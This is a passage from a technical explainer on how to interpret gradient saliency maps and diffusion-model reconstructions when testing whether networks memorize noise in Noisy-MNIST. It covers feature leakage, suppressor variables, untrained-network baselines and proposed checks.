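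In a network that has memorized noise, the contribution falls even more sharply than the brightness between training and test images. The response drops to a quarter, so its square drops to about a sixteenth, and the contribution falls from 2.25 to about 0.14. On fresh noise, both class scores receive roughly this amount. Their difference averages zero, so the network guesses on new images even though its maps are bright.

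For the difference $f$, the same calculation gives positive or negative contributions, which show whether a patch supports or opposes the network's answer. It makes sense to report these for the correct class, averaged over all images. The identity holds for a whole patch but does not divide the score fairly among its pixels. The product of gradient and input is zero at every black pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, even where blankness distinguishes the digit 0 from a 1, and a single pixel's product can be negative when the patch's total is positive.

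### Why deeper networks differ

Some small changes to the network barely affect the calculations. For example, Huang and colleagues used filters that set negative responses to zero and square the positive ones. Half the product of gradient and input is still exact for these filters. The untrained map is half as bright on average, but the ratio between its two halves is still 1/SNR.

Using a plain ReLU changes the baseline. Its derivative is 1 for any positive response, however large, so a faint digit and a strong noise patch activate about the same number of random filters. In an untrained two-layer ReLU network without biases, the two halves of the map are therefore about equally bright, whereas the ratio in the quadratic network was 30 to 1. Both results are derived mathematically for random weights. A researcher who applied the quadratic network's baseline to a ReLU network would mistake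 an even map for a sign that training had shifted the network's sensitivity toward the digit.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that in a ReLU network without biases (constants that a layer adds to its responses), the products of each pixel and its gradient add up to exactly the output, at any depth. This sum needs no factor of one half, because doubling the input doubles the output instead of quadrupling it. In a network with biases, the output is this sum plus the products of each bias and its gradient.

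Even when the total is exact, there is no unique way to divide it between digit and noise in a deep network, because later layers combine the two halves. A feature of the digit can activate a unit that also receives input from the noise patch, so the gradient on the noise depends on which digit is next to it. This doesn't happen in the quadratic network, because each filter's response to one patch enters the score separately.

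A gradient is also a local measurement, and in deep networks it can differ greatly from the effect of removing an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Increasing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened. Gradient times input is also 0.034, about 3% of the true change.

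Deeper networks still need to be compared with untrained ones, but for Noisy-MNIST the comparison should use the share of a gradient map's brightness that falls on the noise patch. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead compared the directions of edges within maps, before and after giving new random weights to the convolutional and linear layers of pretrained image networks, and averaged the results over 565 test images. In the convolutional networks, plain gradient maps were among those that changed the most by this measure. The paper notes that this shows the maps are sensitive to the weights, not that they are faithful. But two maps of a Noisy-MNIST image could have completely different speckle and still put the same share of their brightness on the noise patch.

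### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such maps, covering among other things the exact output, the display, random seeds and at least one check with random weights or shuffled labels. For a signal-and-noise image, a shorter list covers the main choices:

- the scale factor, pixel range, noise level and number of training images;
- the differentiated output: the raw score of the correct class, the difference between scores, or a probability;
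- the display: signed or absolute values, any clipping or smoothing, and one colour scale for both patches;
- maps of the same images before training, from the same starting weights;
- maps of both training and test images, with the number of images and how the researcher chose them;
- the strength of the map on each half, averaged over all images and listed separately for each random seed;
- each patch's contribution to the score, if the network allows an exact one, or the change in output after replacing the patch if it does not.

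## When input gradients point at the wrong pixels

People who look at a gradient map usually assume that the network relies most on the brightest pixels. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption in 2021 with BlockMNIST, their dataset of images that each contain a digit and a meaningless line pattern in random order. Their networks did not need the line pattern, so the gradient maps should have highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark.

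Maps from ordinarily trained networks covered both the digit and the line pattern. This happened with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and with a fully connected network, whether the digits were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten. Shah and colleagues then trained networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. Maps from these networks covered the digit and mostly left the line pattern dark. The pattern was the same in both experiments, so its lines alone cannot explain why the first maps were bright there. The experiments differed in whether digits ever appeared where the pattern was.

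Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage, meaning that an input gradient highlights places that are informative in other images but not in the one being explained. A BlockMNIST network has to recognise a digit in either half of the image, so a few digit-like strokes drawn over the line pattern would change its score. The gradient measures the effect of such changes, so it correctly shows how the network would respond to a slightly different image, but it is a misleading guide to which pixels produced the current prediction.

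Several more elaborate methods also highlighted both the digit and the line pattern. Among them, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image, and occlusion covers small squares of the image and records how the output changes. The others were guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer.

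### Feature leakage with ten numbers

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified BlockMNIST. In its smallest version, each image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. For example, an image with the label +1 could be

$$x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0,\; 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).$$

The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width at its maximum-margin solution. This is the solution that makes the lowest correct score in the training data as high as possible for a given size of weights. In the proof, the network depends only on the sum of the first five numbers, $S = x_1 + \dots + x_5$, and up to a constant factor its score is

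$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+S) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-S),$$

which equals $2S$ when $S$ lies between −1 and 1. The gradient is therefore equally large at all five of the first numbers and zero at the last five. It rules out the places that never hold the signal, but it does not single out the third number, the only one that matters in this image.

The theorem guarantees that one maximum-margin solution has this gradient, but it holds only when the noise is very faint. With ten blocks, the noise in each block must be less than a hundredth of the signal's length. In an experiment without noise, a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five numbers, as predicted.

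The zero gradient at the last five numbers carries over to Noisy-MNIST, whose digit is always in the same half, only if the network can distinguish the halves. Otherwise, leakage is possible. ResNet18 can distinguish them to some extent. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained with the digit at the top scored only about 55% when it was at the bottom, probably because they used the image's borders to locate it. Han and colleagues' classifier cannot tell the halves apart because it treats both patches alike.

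Leakage can therefore occur in that classifier even when the digit is fixed. A filter that matches the digit exactly leaves a normal or inverted copy of it on the noise half. One can derive that the noise half is typically about $\sigma/\|\mu\|$ times as bright as the digit half. With standardized pixels, this ratio is about 0.36 at a scale factor of 0.1 and 0.07 at 0.5.

### Retraining on the brightest or dimmest pixels

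Ordinary photographs have no block that is known to be meaningless. For these, Shah and colleagues devised a test called DiffROAR, which takes four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. Set all other pixels to zero.
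3. Train new networks of the same type on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the test accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive result means that pixels with large gradients are more useful than pixels with small ones, and a negative result means the reverse. A random ranking gives zero on average. The new training is necessary because a network trained only on whole photographs may fail on mostly black ones for reasons unrelated to which pixels remain.

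For fully connected networks, the difference was positive on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but no better than random for most values of $k$ on Fashion MNIST (small greyscale clothing images). For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes from ImageNet, it was negative when $k$ was below about 40%. Three other image networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at $k = 20\%$. The difference was therefore not always negative, but none of these gradients ranked pixels well.

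Kim and colleagues found something similar in 2019 when they removed increasing shares of pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network each time. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.5568 when they removed the pixels ranked most important by gradient and 0.5562 when they removed pixels at random. A good ranking would have lowered accuracy faster and given a smaller area.

These tests assume that the new networks learn the same features as the original one. The pattern of blanked pixels can also reveal the label, because it comes from a network that has already classified the image. Showing that the line pattern in BlockMNIST is irrelevant requires no retraining or pixel ranking, so BlockMNIST is the stronger evidence of a mismatch, although its images are much simpler.

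### Why adversarial training helps

Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to raise the loss, produced much better maps. On BlockMNIST their gradients covered only the digit. Their DiffROAR values were positive on all four datasets for every $k$ below 100% and increased with the size of the alterations used in training.

The ten-number example suggests a reason. If an adversary can change every number by up to 0.35, the sum of the first five can shift by 1.75, enough to reverse the answer of a network that relies on that sum. A network can limit this effect by using a separate unit with a threshold for each position, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_3 - 1)$, which stays at zero until $x_3$ exceeds 1/3. When the third number is 1 and the others are 0, only the unit for the third position is active, so the gradient is zero at every other position.

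Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a network of this form. They couldn't prove it, but their trained networks had mostly negative biases, which act as thresholds, and the most influential units each responded mainly to a single position. The details of the conjecture need correcting, because it concerns changes close to 0.5, but direct calculation shows that with five possible positions and thresholds of 1/3, an adversary can reverse the answer with changes above 0.4. With thresholds of 1/2, the network would withstand any change below 0.5 and have the same clean gradient.

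Adversarial training produces a different network, so a clean map from the adversarially trained network doesn't show whether the ordinary one memorized noise.

### A patch that never changes

Kim and colleagues found misplaced gradients with a simpler design. They placed the same random patch in the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. The patch didn't improve test accuracy, which was 73.1% with it and 74.6% without it, but saliency maps consistently had nonzero gradients in the patch region across the test images. Because the patch was the same in every image, memorizing individual noise patches can't explain the gradients.

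In a ReLU network, a pixel has a nonzero gradient only if at least one unit with a positive response connects it to the output in every layer. Kim and colleagues propose that ordinary training doesn't switch off the units that respond to irrelevant features, so the gradient can reach irrelevant pixels.

To test this, Kim and colleagues separated object from background in 100 correctly classified photographs, then switched off the network's internal responses to one or the other, a few at a time. Switching off the object responses reduced the correct class's lead more, so these responses mattered more to the decision. In pictures of the layers, however, the network seemed to pass background and object features forward about equally often. This supports the explanation, but they judged the frequency by eye and left an exact count to later work.

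They also developed a remedy called Rectified Gradient (RectGrad). It multiplies each unit's response by the gradient that reaches it, and passes the gradient further back only if the product exceeds a threshold. To compare methods, they added up the absolute values of each map inside the corner. One version of RectGrad had the lowest total. The standard version and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's response with its response to a reference image, also had low totals, while the plain gradient and the other methods had substantial ones.

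Kim and colleagues reported these amounts as boxplots without exact figures. The patch covers 9.8% of the image area, so a useful reference value is the 9.8% of brightness that a completely even map would put on it. RectGrad would also need its own baseline on Noisy-MNIST, because its last step multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which favours strong noise over a faint digit.

The corner patch seems to conflict with the BlockMNIST experiment in which fixing the digit's position removed the effect. One difference is that Shah and colleagues compared the line pattern with the digit and found it became much darker, whereas Kim and colleagues asked whether the corner's gradient was close to zero. Small filters learned from the rest of the photograph also operate in the corner, which is another form of leakage. Initial weights that training barely changed could contribute too.

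Shah and colleagues tested whether randomness left over from initialization explains the poor gradient maps of networks trained on four ordinary image datasets. After training, the gradients were at least ten times larger than the initial gradients and uncorrelated with them, so leftover randomness doesn't explain those networks' poor maps. This result doesn't automatically apply to Noisy-MNIST, where even an untrained quadratic network's map is much brighter on the noise patch.

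### Pixels that cancel noise

In the experiments with the line pattern and the corner patch, the network barely needed the highlighted pixels. A pixel can also be unrelated to the label and still improve the network's predictions. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two inputs, which can stand for two pixels:

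$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to it, such as a change in lighting. Suppose one image has $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, and another has $s = -1$ and $d = 5$. The first pixel is 4 in both, although the labels differ. The second pixel is 3 and then 5, which reveals only the lighting. Subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly, as 1 and then −1.

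The best classifier therefore has the weights 1 and −1, and its gradient is equally large at both pixels. If the second pixel received only a tenth of the disturbance, its weight would have to be −10, and the gradient would be ten times as large at this pixel, which is unrelated to the label, as at the one with the signal.

Whether this gradient is wrong depends on what "important" means. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that influence a model from features that have a statistical relation to the label. The second pixel influences the model but is statistically unrelated to the label. Wilming and colleagues argue that people usually take a highlighted feature to be related to the label. In their example, the normal level of a medical marker differs between the sexes. A model can use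 a patient's sex to correct the marker even if the disease is equally common in both, and a doctor who sees sex highlighted might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

When we probe what a network has learned, a bright suppressor pixel correctly shows that the network uses that pixel, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has found a signal there or memorized the noise.

Wilming and colleagues tested the problem on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the label was in the upper-left and upper-right. Linear classifiers used the upper-right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper-left, and many explanation methods highlighted the upper-right corner, which contained no signal. The plain gradient highlighted it too, because for a linear model the gradient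 is the list of weights.

They scored each method by how often it ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an image, levelled off at about 0.6 when scored on maps averaged over images. The best methods approached 1 and relied on the covariance between each pixel and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the two-pixel example, the output is $s$, which varies with the first pixel but not with the second, so the covariance correctly gives the second pixel no importance.

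### Why separate noise patches contain no suppressors

Noise cancelling requires noise in the signal pixels and another pixel that is correlated with that noise. Suppose the first pixel is signal plus noise, the second is only noise, and the two noises have equal strength and correlation $r$. For Gaussian noise, the best linear weights are proportional to

$$(1,\; -r).$$

This follows from the standard formula for a linear classifier. If $r = 0$, the second pixel gets no weight. If $r = 0.9$, it gets almost as much weight as the first, and subtracting the weighted pixel removes 81% of the noise variance.

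In Noisy-MNIST, the signal patch contains no added noise, and the noise patch is independent of the digit, so there is nothing to cancel. Subtracting each image's average brightness after joining the halves could change this, because the average of the noise patch would shift every digit pixel by a small random amount, typically about 0.018 for standard Gaussian noise. Preprocessing the digit before joining the halves avoids the problem.

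Mixing independent noise into the signal doesn't create suppressors either, because the noise in a background pixel is unrelated to the noise inside the figure. Blurring the noise does create them, because neighbouring pixels then share most of their noise. Clark and colleagues compared these two cases in XAI-TRIS, their dataset of T-shaped and L-shaped figures. The accuracies they report suggest that the classifiers cancelled the blurred noise. With figures in fixed places, logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy in independent noise at a signal weight of 0.03, but 100% in blurred noise at a weight of only 0.02.

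### Explanation methods against edge detectors

Clark and colleagues then compared 16 explanation methods with four maps that needed no network: random values, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters). One of their scores was the share of a map's total importance that fell on the informative pixels. They used only test images that every suitable network had classified correctly.

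Blurred noise lowered the scores in most settings, and the drop was clearest when the figures appeared at random positions and angles. The Laplace filter beat nearly all the explanation methods in that task with blurred noise, and also in a task where the label depended on the combined signs of a T and an L. No method was best in every setting. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps, so good classification did not guarantee a good explanation.

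An edge detector would produce the same map for any network, so it can outscore other methods without explaining the network. Its success shows that sharp figures on a smooth background are easy to find, and that a method can score well by finding outlines. Clark and colleagues caution that the randomly placed figures were unusually visible, because the networks needed a strong signal to reach 80% accuracy.

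*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in scores that do not use known answers. It tested maps that carried almost no information, including one with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels. That map did about as well as genuine ones on Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence a network loses when the map dims the image. Average Drop also agreed least with the true quality of the maps on artificial images of geometric shapes, where the answers were known. The equivalent precaution for a signal-and-noise image is to score an even map first, which puts 50% of its brightness on the noise patch whatever the network has learned.

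### Correcting for suppressors

The covariance correction works well for linear models, but extending it to neural networks proved harder. Clark and colleagues found that two earlier extensions did poorly when the figures moved. In 2025, Gjølbye and colleagues introduced PatternLocal, which applies the correction separately around each image. It first fits a linear model $w$ to the network's behaviour near the image, as LIME does. It then gives extra weight to training images that resemble the one being explained and calculates, for each pixel $j$,

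$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w^\top x,$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the linear model's output and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the result. The values $a_j$ form the corrected map.

In a test with three inputs, one of them a suppressor, PatternLocal gave the suppressor almost no importance, while LIME and the plain gradient gave it substantial importance. The proof for this example uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the correction fades if the method gives weight only to very similar images. If the data and this weighting are both Gaussian, one can derive that the map approaches the uncorrected weights $w$ as the neighbourhood shrinks.

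On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in most of the nonlinear tasks. When figures were placed randomly in blurred noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did the same as the edge detectors or worse. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with blurred noise in the task with combined signs, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, as expected if it removes suppressors.

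The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were less favourable. When every region of the image was counted, 96.9% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 93.3% for the plain gradient and 89.4% for Integrated Gradients. When only the most highlighted regions were counted, PatternLocal's map was closest to the lesions by a distance measure, but 82.7% of its importance still fell outside them. Integrated Gradients had a lower average, 53.8%, with large differences between images. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the settings on images with known answers, which are not available for ordinary photographs.

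If PatternLocal uses many images with fresh noise and weights them equally, its formula implies that it would not remove memorized noise from a Noisy-MNIST map. Independent noise pixels of equal variance do not covary, so each pixel's covariance with the output is proportional to its own weight, and the pattern on the noise patch stays the same. A bright area that disappears after the correction therefore points to noise cancelling, while one that remains has another cause.

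### Finding the cause of a bright noise patch

A bright noise patch in a gradient map has at least four possible causes, which can occur together. The table lists a check for each. The combination of checks is a proposal based on the experiments and derivations above, not a published procedure.

| Cause | Check | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized noise | Compare maps and score contributions for training noise and fresh noise, on one scale | Both are stronger for training noise, and giving training images fresh noise lowers their accuracy |
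| Leftover initial weights | Compare maps of the same images before and after training, using fresh noise | The speckle is similar and has grown little |
| Feature leakage | Compare the bright pattern with digit shapes, then replace the noise patch | The pattern resembles a digit, and predictions barely change |
| Noise cancelling | Measure the correlation between noise in the two halves, then replace the noise patch in new images | The noises are correlated, and accuracy on new images falls |

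Fresh noise matters when comparing a trained network's map with the map from its initial weights. In Han and colleagues' quadratic network, the map of a training image partly copies the image's noise patch even before training, and memorization strengthens that copy. The maps before and after training could therefore look alike even if the network had memorized a great deal.

A newer method could help confirm memorization by tracing a prediction back to the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) measure how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's weights, then differentiate that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the training image influenced the prediction. In their experiments, it revealed networks that relied on an added patch as a shortcut.

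A researcher could apply this to Noisy-MNIST by placing a training image's noise patch beside a new digit. If the network has memorized that patch, the method should identify the training image it came from and highlight that image's noise half. But the map is itself a gradient with respect to pixels, so it also needs to be compared with one from an untrained network.

Noise cancellation can't explain the published Noisy-MNIST maps at a scale factor of 0.1, because there is no noise to cancel. Leakage is also unlikely, because it requires filters that have learned the digit, and the classifier's test accuracy was only about 50%. The remaining possible explanations are memorized noise and leftover initial weights, whose effects look alike on the test images in those maps.

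## Reading a diffusion model's denoised images

A diffusion model has no class score to differentiate, so Han and colleagues examined its denoised reconstructions instead of input gradients. Making one from a Noisy-MNIST image $x_0$ takes four steps:

1. Draw diffusion noise $\varepsilon$, one standard Gaussian value for each of the 1,568 pixels.
2. Mix it with the image to get $x_t = \alpha x_0 + \beta\varepsilon$.
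3. Give $x_t$ to the trained network, which outputs $\hat\varepsilon$, its estimate of the diffusion noise.
4. Subtract the estimate and rescale: $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \beta\hat\varepsilon)/\alpha$.

Substituting the second step into the fourth gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon).$$

The reconstruction is the true image plus $\beta/\alpha$ times the error in the network's estimate. The true image is in this formula whether or not the network has learned anything about it, so the reconstructions are easy to misread.

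The diffusion time $t$ sets the proportions of the mixture, with $\alpha = e^{-t}$ and $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. Han and colleagues mainly used $t = 0.2$, where $\alpha = 0.82$ and $\beta = 0.57$. They repeated the experiment at $t = 0.8$, where $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.89$. The factor $\beta/\alpha$ is about 0.70 at $t = 0.2$ and 2.0 at $t = 0.8$.

They made the pictures from test images and concluded that the diffusion model had learned both the digit and the noise patch. They reached the same conclusion at scale factors of 0.1 and 0.5, at both diffusion times, and with all ten digits at a scale factor of 0.1. They don't state the pixel range, the colour scale, or whether each picture comes from one draw of diffusion noise or an average over many. No public code appears to be available to check these details.

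### What an untrained network would show

The baselines in this section are derivations, not published results. They assume noise patches of independent standard Gaussian values, as in Noisy-MNIST.

Suppose a network always outputs zero. At $t = 0.2$ its reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_0 + 0.70\,\varepsilon.$$

The noise patch has a standard deviation of 1, so it is still stronger than the diffusion noise added to it. The correlation between the reconstructed patch and the true one is 0.82. A viewer would find most bright and dark pixels in the right places, although the network had contributed nothing. At $t = 0.8$ the correlation is 0.45.

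A second reason for caution is that the test images contain noise patches the network has never seen. If a reconstruction contains a faithful copy of one, the copy came from the input. A network that had only memorized its training images would tend to put a training patch there instead.

The digit half is more informative at a low scale factor. With standardized pixels and $s = 0.1$, the strokes differ from the background by about 0.32, while the leftover diffusion noise has a standard deviation of 0.70. The zero-output network's reconstruction then has a correlation of only 0.14 with the true digit, or 0.04 if the pixels run from 0 to 1. At $s = 0.5$, the correlations are 0.58 and 0.21. A clear digit at $s = 0.1$ would therefore be some evidence of learning, provided the picture came from a single draw.

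Averaging the reconstructions removes even that evidence. The mean of 2,000 reconstructions from a zero-output network is the true image plus noise with a standard deviation of $0.70/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.016$, so both the faint digit and the noise patch would look almost perfect. Han and colleagues averaged the training loss over 2,000 draws per image in their experiment with artificial data, so they may have averaged the pictures as well. A researcher who wants one number per image should calculate the squared error for each draw and then average the errors.

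### The best denoiser for random noise

A network that has learned the noise distribution perfectly, without memorizing any patch, does only a little better than one that outputs zero. Each pixel in the noise patch is independent of the others, so its neighbours offer no help. The best estimate, by the standard formula for Gaussian variables, is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \alpha x_t,$$

which corresponds to predicting $\hat\varepsilon = \beta x_t$. The mean squared error per pixel is $\beta^2 = 0.33$ at $t = 0.2$, against $0.70^2 = 0.49$ for the zero-output network.

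The two reconstructions differ only in contrast. One is $x_t$ multiplied by 0.82, and the other is $x_t$ divided by 0.82. If a program scales each picture to its own brightest pixel, the two look identical, and a viewer can't distinguish a perfect model of the noise from no model.

George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, analysed diffusion models trained on exactly this kind of data. Their images are pure standard Gaussian noise, like a noise patch without a digit, and they mix in diffusion noise with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They define memorization by comparing the trained network with two ideal ones. The first is the best denoiser for the true distribution. The second is the best denoiser for the finite training set, whose reconstruction is a weighted average of the training images:

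$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,x_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \alpha x_i\|^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

A network memorizes to the extent that it approaches the second denoiser instead of the first. The weights $p_i$ add up to 1, and an image gets a large weight if its product with $\alpha$ is close to the noisy input. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026) describes how the network's output points to the closest training image when little diffusion noise is left. With only 100 noise patches of 784 pixels, the same thing happens at both $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.8$, because random patches are so far apart that nearly all the weight goes to one image.

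Some networks fall between these two ideals, depending on the training set without recalling individual images. A simple example is a linear denoiser, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels. After training on 100 noise patches, the best linear denoiser keeps the part of its input that is a linear combination of those patches and removes the rest. It therefore reconstructs training patches well but discards most of a new noise patch.

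The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the noise patch for each type of denoiser. "Fresh" means a noise patch that was not in the training set.

| Denoiser | Training patch, t = 0.2 | Fresh patch, t = 0.2 | Training patch, t = 0.8 | Fresh patch, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs zero as its noise estimate | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Returns a blank patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
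| Best for the noise distribution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best linear fit to 100 training patches | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Recalls the closest of 100 training images | 0 | About 1.8 | 0 | About 1.9 |

An error well below 0.33 on training patches at $t = 0.2$ is evidence of memorization in the broad sense, because no denoiser that uses only the noise distribution can reach an error that low. The same network's error on fresh patches should be above 0.33.

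The digit half needs different baselines because the digit is faint. At $s = 0.1$ with standardized pixels, a blank patch has an error of only 0.01 per pixel, so a small error doesn't show that the network has reproduced the digit. The correlation with the true digit and the error divided by that of a blank patch are more useful measures. Comparing the reconstruction with the average zero and the average one can also show whether the network returns the same digit shape for every image in a class.

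### Why Han and colleagues' network cannot learn the noise distribution

The diffusion model in the Noisy-MNIST experiments applies the same function to each patch:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\langle w_r, x\rangle^2\,w_r,$$

where $w_r$ is one of $m = 100$ filters and $f(x)$ is the estimate of the diffusion noise in that patch. The network squares each filter's response, so reversing the sign of every pixel leaves the output unchanged: $f(-x) = f(x)$. The ideal estimate for the noise patch is $\beta x_t$, which does change sign.

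The consequence is severe, and Han and colleagues don't discuss it. The following derivation assumes that the noise patch has not influenced the weights. The noisy patch $x_t$ and its mirror image $-x_t$ are then equally likely, and the diffusion noise in one is the negative of that in the other. The network has to give both the same answer. Any answer that helps with one does equal harm with the other, so the product of estimate and true diffusion noise averages to zero:

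$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_t) - \varepsilon\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_t)\|^2.$$

The error is smallest when the network outputs zero, so its reconstructions of fresh noise patches at $t = 0.2$ have an average error of at least 0.49 per pixel. Even with unlimited training images, this network could learn nothing useful about the noise patch.

With finite data, the noise patches in the training set don't balance perfectly, and the network can exploit the imbalance. Han and colleagues simplify the training loss by averaging it over the diffusion noise. One term in their formula rewards learning, and the other restrains the size and overlap of the filters. For the noise half, averaging over the training images turns the reward into

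$$\frac{4\alpha\beta}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\|w_r\|^2\,\langle w_r,\bar\xi\rangle, \qquad \bar\xi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i.$$

Only the average of the noise patches, $\bar\xi$, remains in this term. With 100 training images, its length is about 2.8, a tenth of the length of a single patch. The average patch shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, but the average digit does not.

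Aligning a filter with the average patch $\bar\xi$ also aligns it with nearly every training patch. The inner product of $\bar\xi$ with a training patch is about 7.8, give or take 2.8, because the patch is part of the average. With a fresh patch it is zero, give or take 2.8. The noise alignments that Han and colleagues measured can therefore be noise learning, in the sense that they are larger for training patches than for fresh ones. But the filters may have learned only a single average pattern, which isn't enough to reconstruct any one patch. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' theorem, under which the alignments with all the training patches have the same order of magnitude.

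The number of filters also limits how much diffusion noise the network can remove. The network's output is always a weighted sum of its filters, so with 100 filters for 784 pixels it can estimate the noise along at most 100 directions. At least 684/784 of the noise's squared length, or 87%, stays in the reconstruction. So even on training patches, the error is at least 0.43 at $t = 0.2$, which is worse than the 0.33 of a denoiser that has memorized nothing. At $t = 0.8$ it is at least 3.4, much worse than a blank patch. In the experiment with artificial data, the network had 20 filters for 1,000 values, so at least 98% of the diffusion noise remained.

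This limit also applies to the digit half. At $t = 0.8$, a reconstruction from a single draw contains leftover speckle with a standard deviation of at least 1.8, almost six times the contrast of a standardized digit at $s = 0.1$. If the digit is easy to recognise in a reconstruction under these conditions, the picture is probably an average over many draws.

In an average over many draws, learning would make the learned patterns slightly fainter. The mean of the network's estimate over the diffusion noise is

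$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(x_t)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big(\alpha^2\langle w_r,x_0\rangle^2 + \beta^2\|w_r\|^2\big)\,w_r,$$

where $x_0$ now stands for one clean patch. Every coefficient in the sum is positive. According to Han and colleagues' analysis, training also makes the filters' alignments with the signal and the training noise positive. The mean estimate therefore contains some of these patterns, and the fourth step of the procedure subtracts them from the image. If every filter has the shape of the digit and the weights have their best overall size, the digit becomes about 9% fainter at $s = 0.1$ with standardized pixels. Its visibility in an averaged picture therefore comes from the input, not from the network's knowledge of digits.

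Most practical diffusion models don't have this sign symmetry. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, found that a linear component dominates what trained models compute. This component would be correct on its own if the data were Gaussian, and for the noise patch it is $\beta x_t$. With the corresponding formula, they could skip 20–30% of the early steps of image generation without losing quality. A purely quadratic network cannot represent the linear component.

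Adding a linear term would remove the symmetry, but 100 filters would still be too few. Even with unlimited data, such a network could reduce the error on the noise patch only from 0.49 to about 0.47 at $t = 0.2$. Reaching 0.33 takes at least 784 filters, or a different type of network. A quick test for the symmetry is to give a trained network $x_t$ and then $-x_t$. If the two noise estimates are identical, its pictures can't show whether it has learned the distribution of the noise.

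### Comparing training noise with fresh noise

For a network without these restrictions, the most direct test of memorization is to keep the digits fixed and measure the error on each half of the image, first with a noise patch from the training set and then with a fresh one. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) similarly compares training and test images at each level of diffusion noise. It found three regimes across these levels, so a result at one diffusion time may not hold at another.

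The paper also cautions that a gap between training and test error doesn't measure memorization directly. For example, the linear denoiser's error at $t = 0.2$ is 0.06 on training patches and 0.93 on fresh ones, but each new noise patch generated with it would be a random blend of all 100 training patches and wouldn't closely resemble any of them.

Comparing a generated patch with the whole training set can detect such blends. The researcher finds the weighted sum of the 100 training patches that best fits the generated patch, then calculates how much of the patch's squared length that sum explains. The share should be close to 100% for a blend and about 13% (100/784) for an independent random patch. This proposed test is derived from the geometry of random vectors.

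The classifier check with a reused noise patch can also be used on a diffusion model, where the result can be seen directly in the reconstructed image. The researcher places the noise patch from a training zero beside a new image of a one, adds diffusion noise to both, and has the network reconstruct them. A network that has memorized whole training images would match the noise patch to the zero, since the digit is much fainter, and draw a zero, while a network that has learned general digit shapes should draw a one. This test is also a proposal, and it requires a network in which the two halves of the image can influence each other. Han and colleagues' network processes them separately, so changing the noise patch has no effect on the reconstructed digit.

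### Finding the nearest training image

Most methods for detecting memorization look for generated images that closely match a particular training image, as *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) describes. A common version compares the generated image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images, and counts the image as memorized if the first distance is much smaller.

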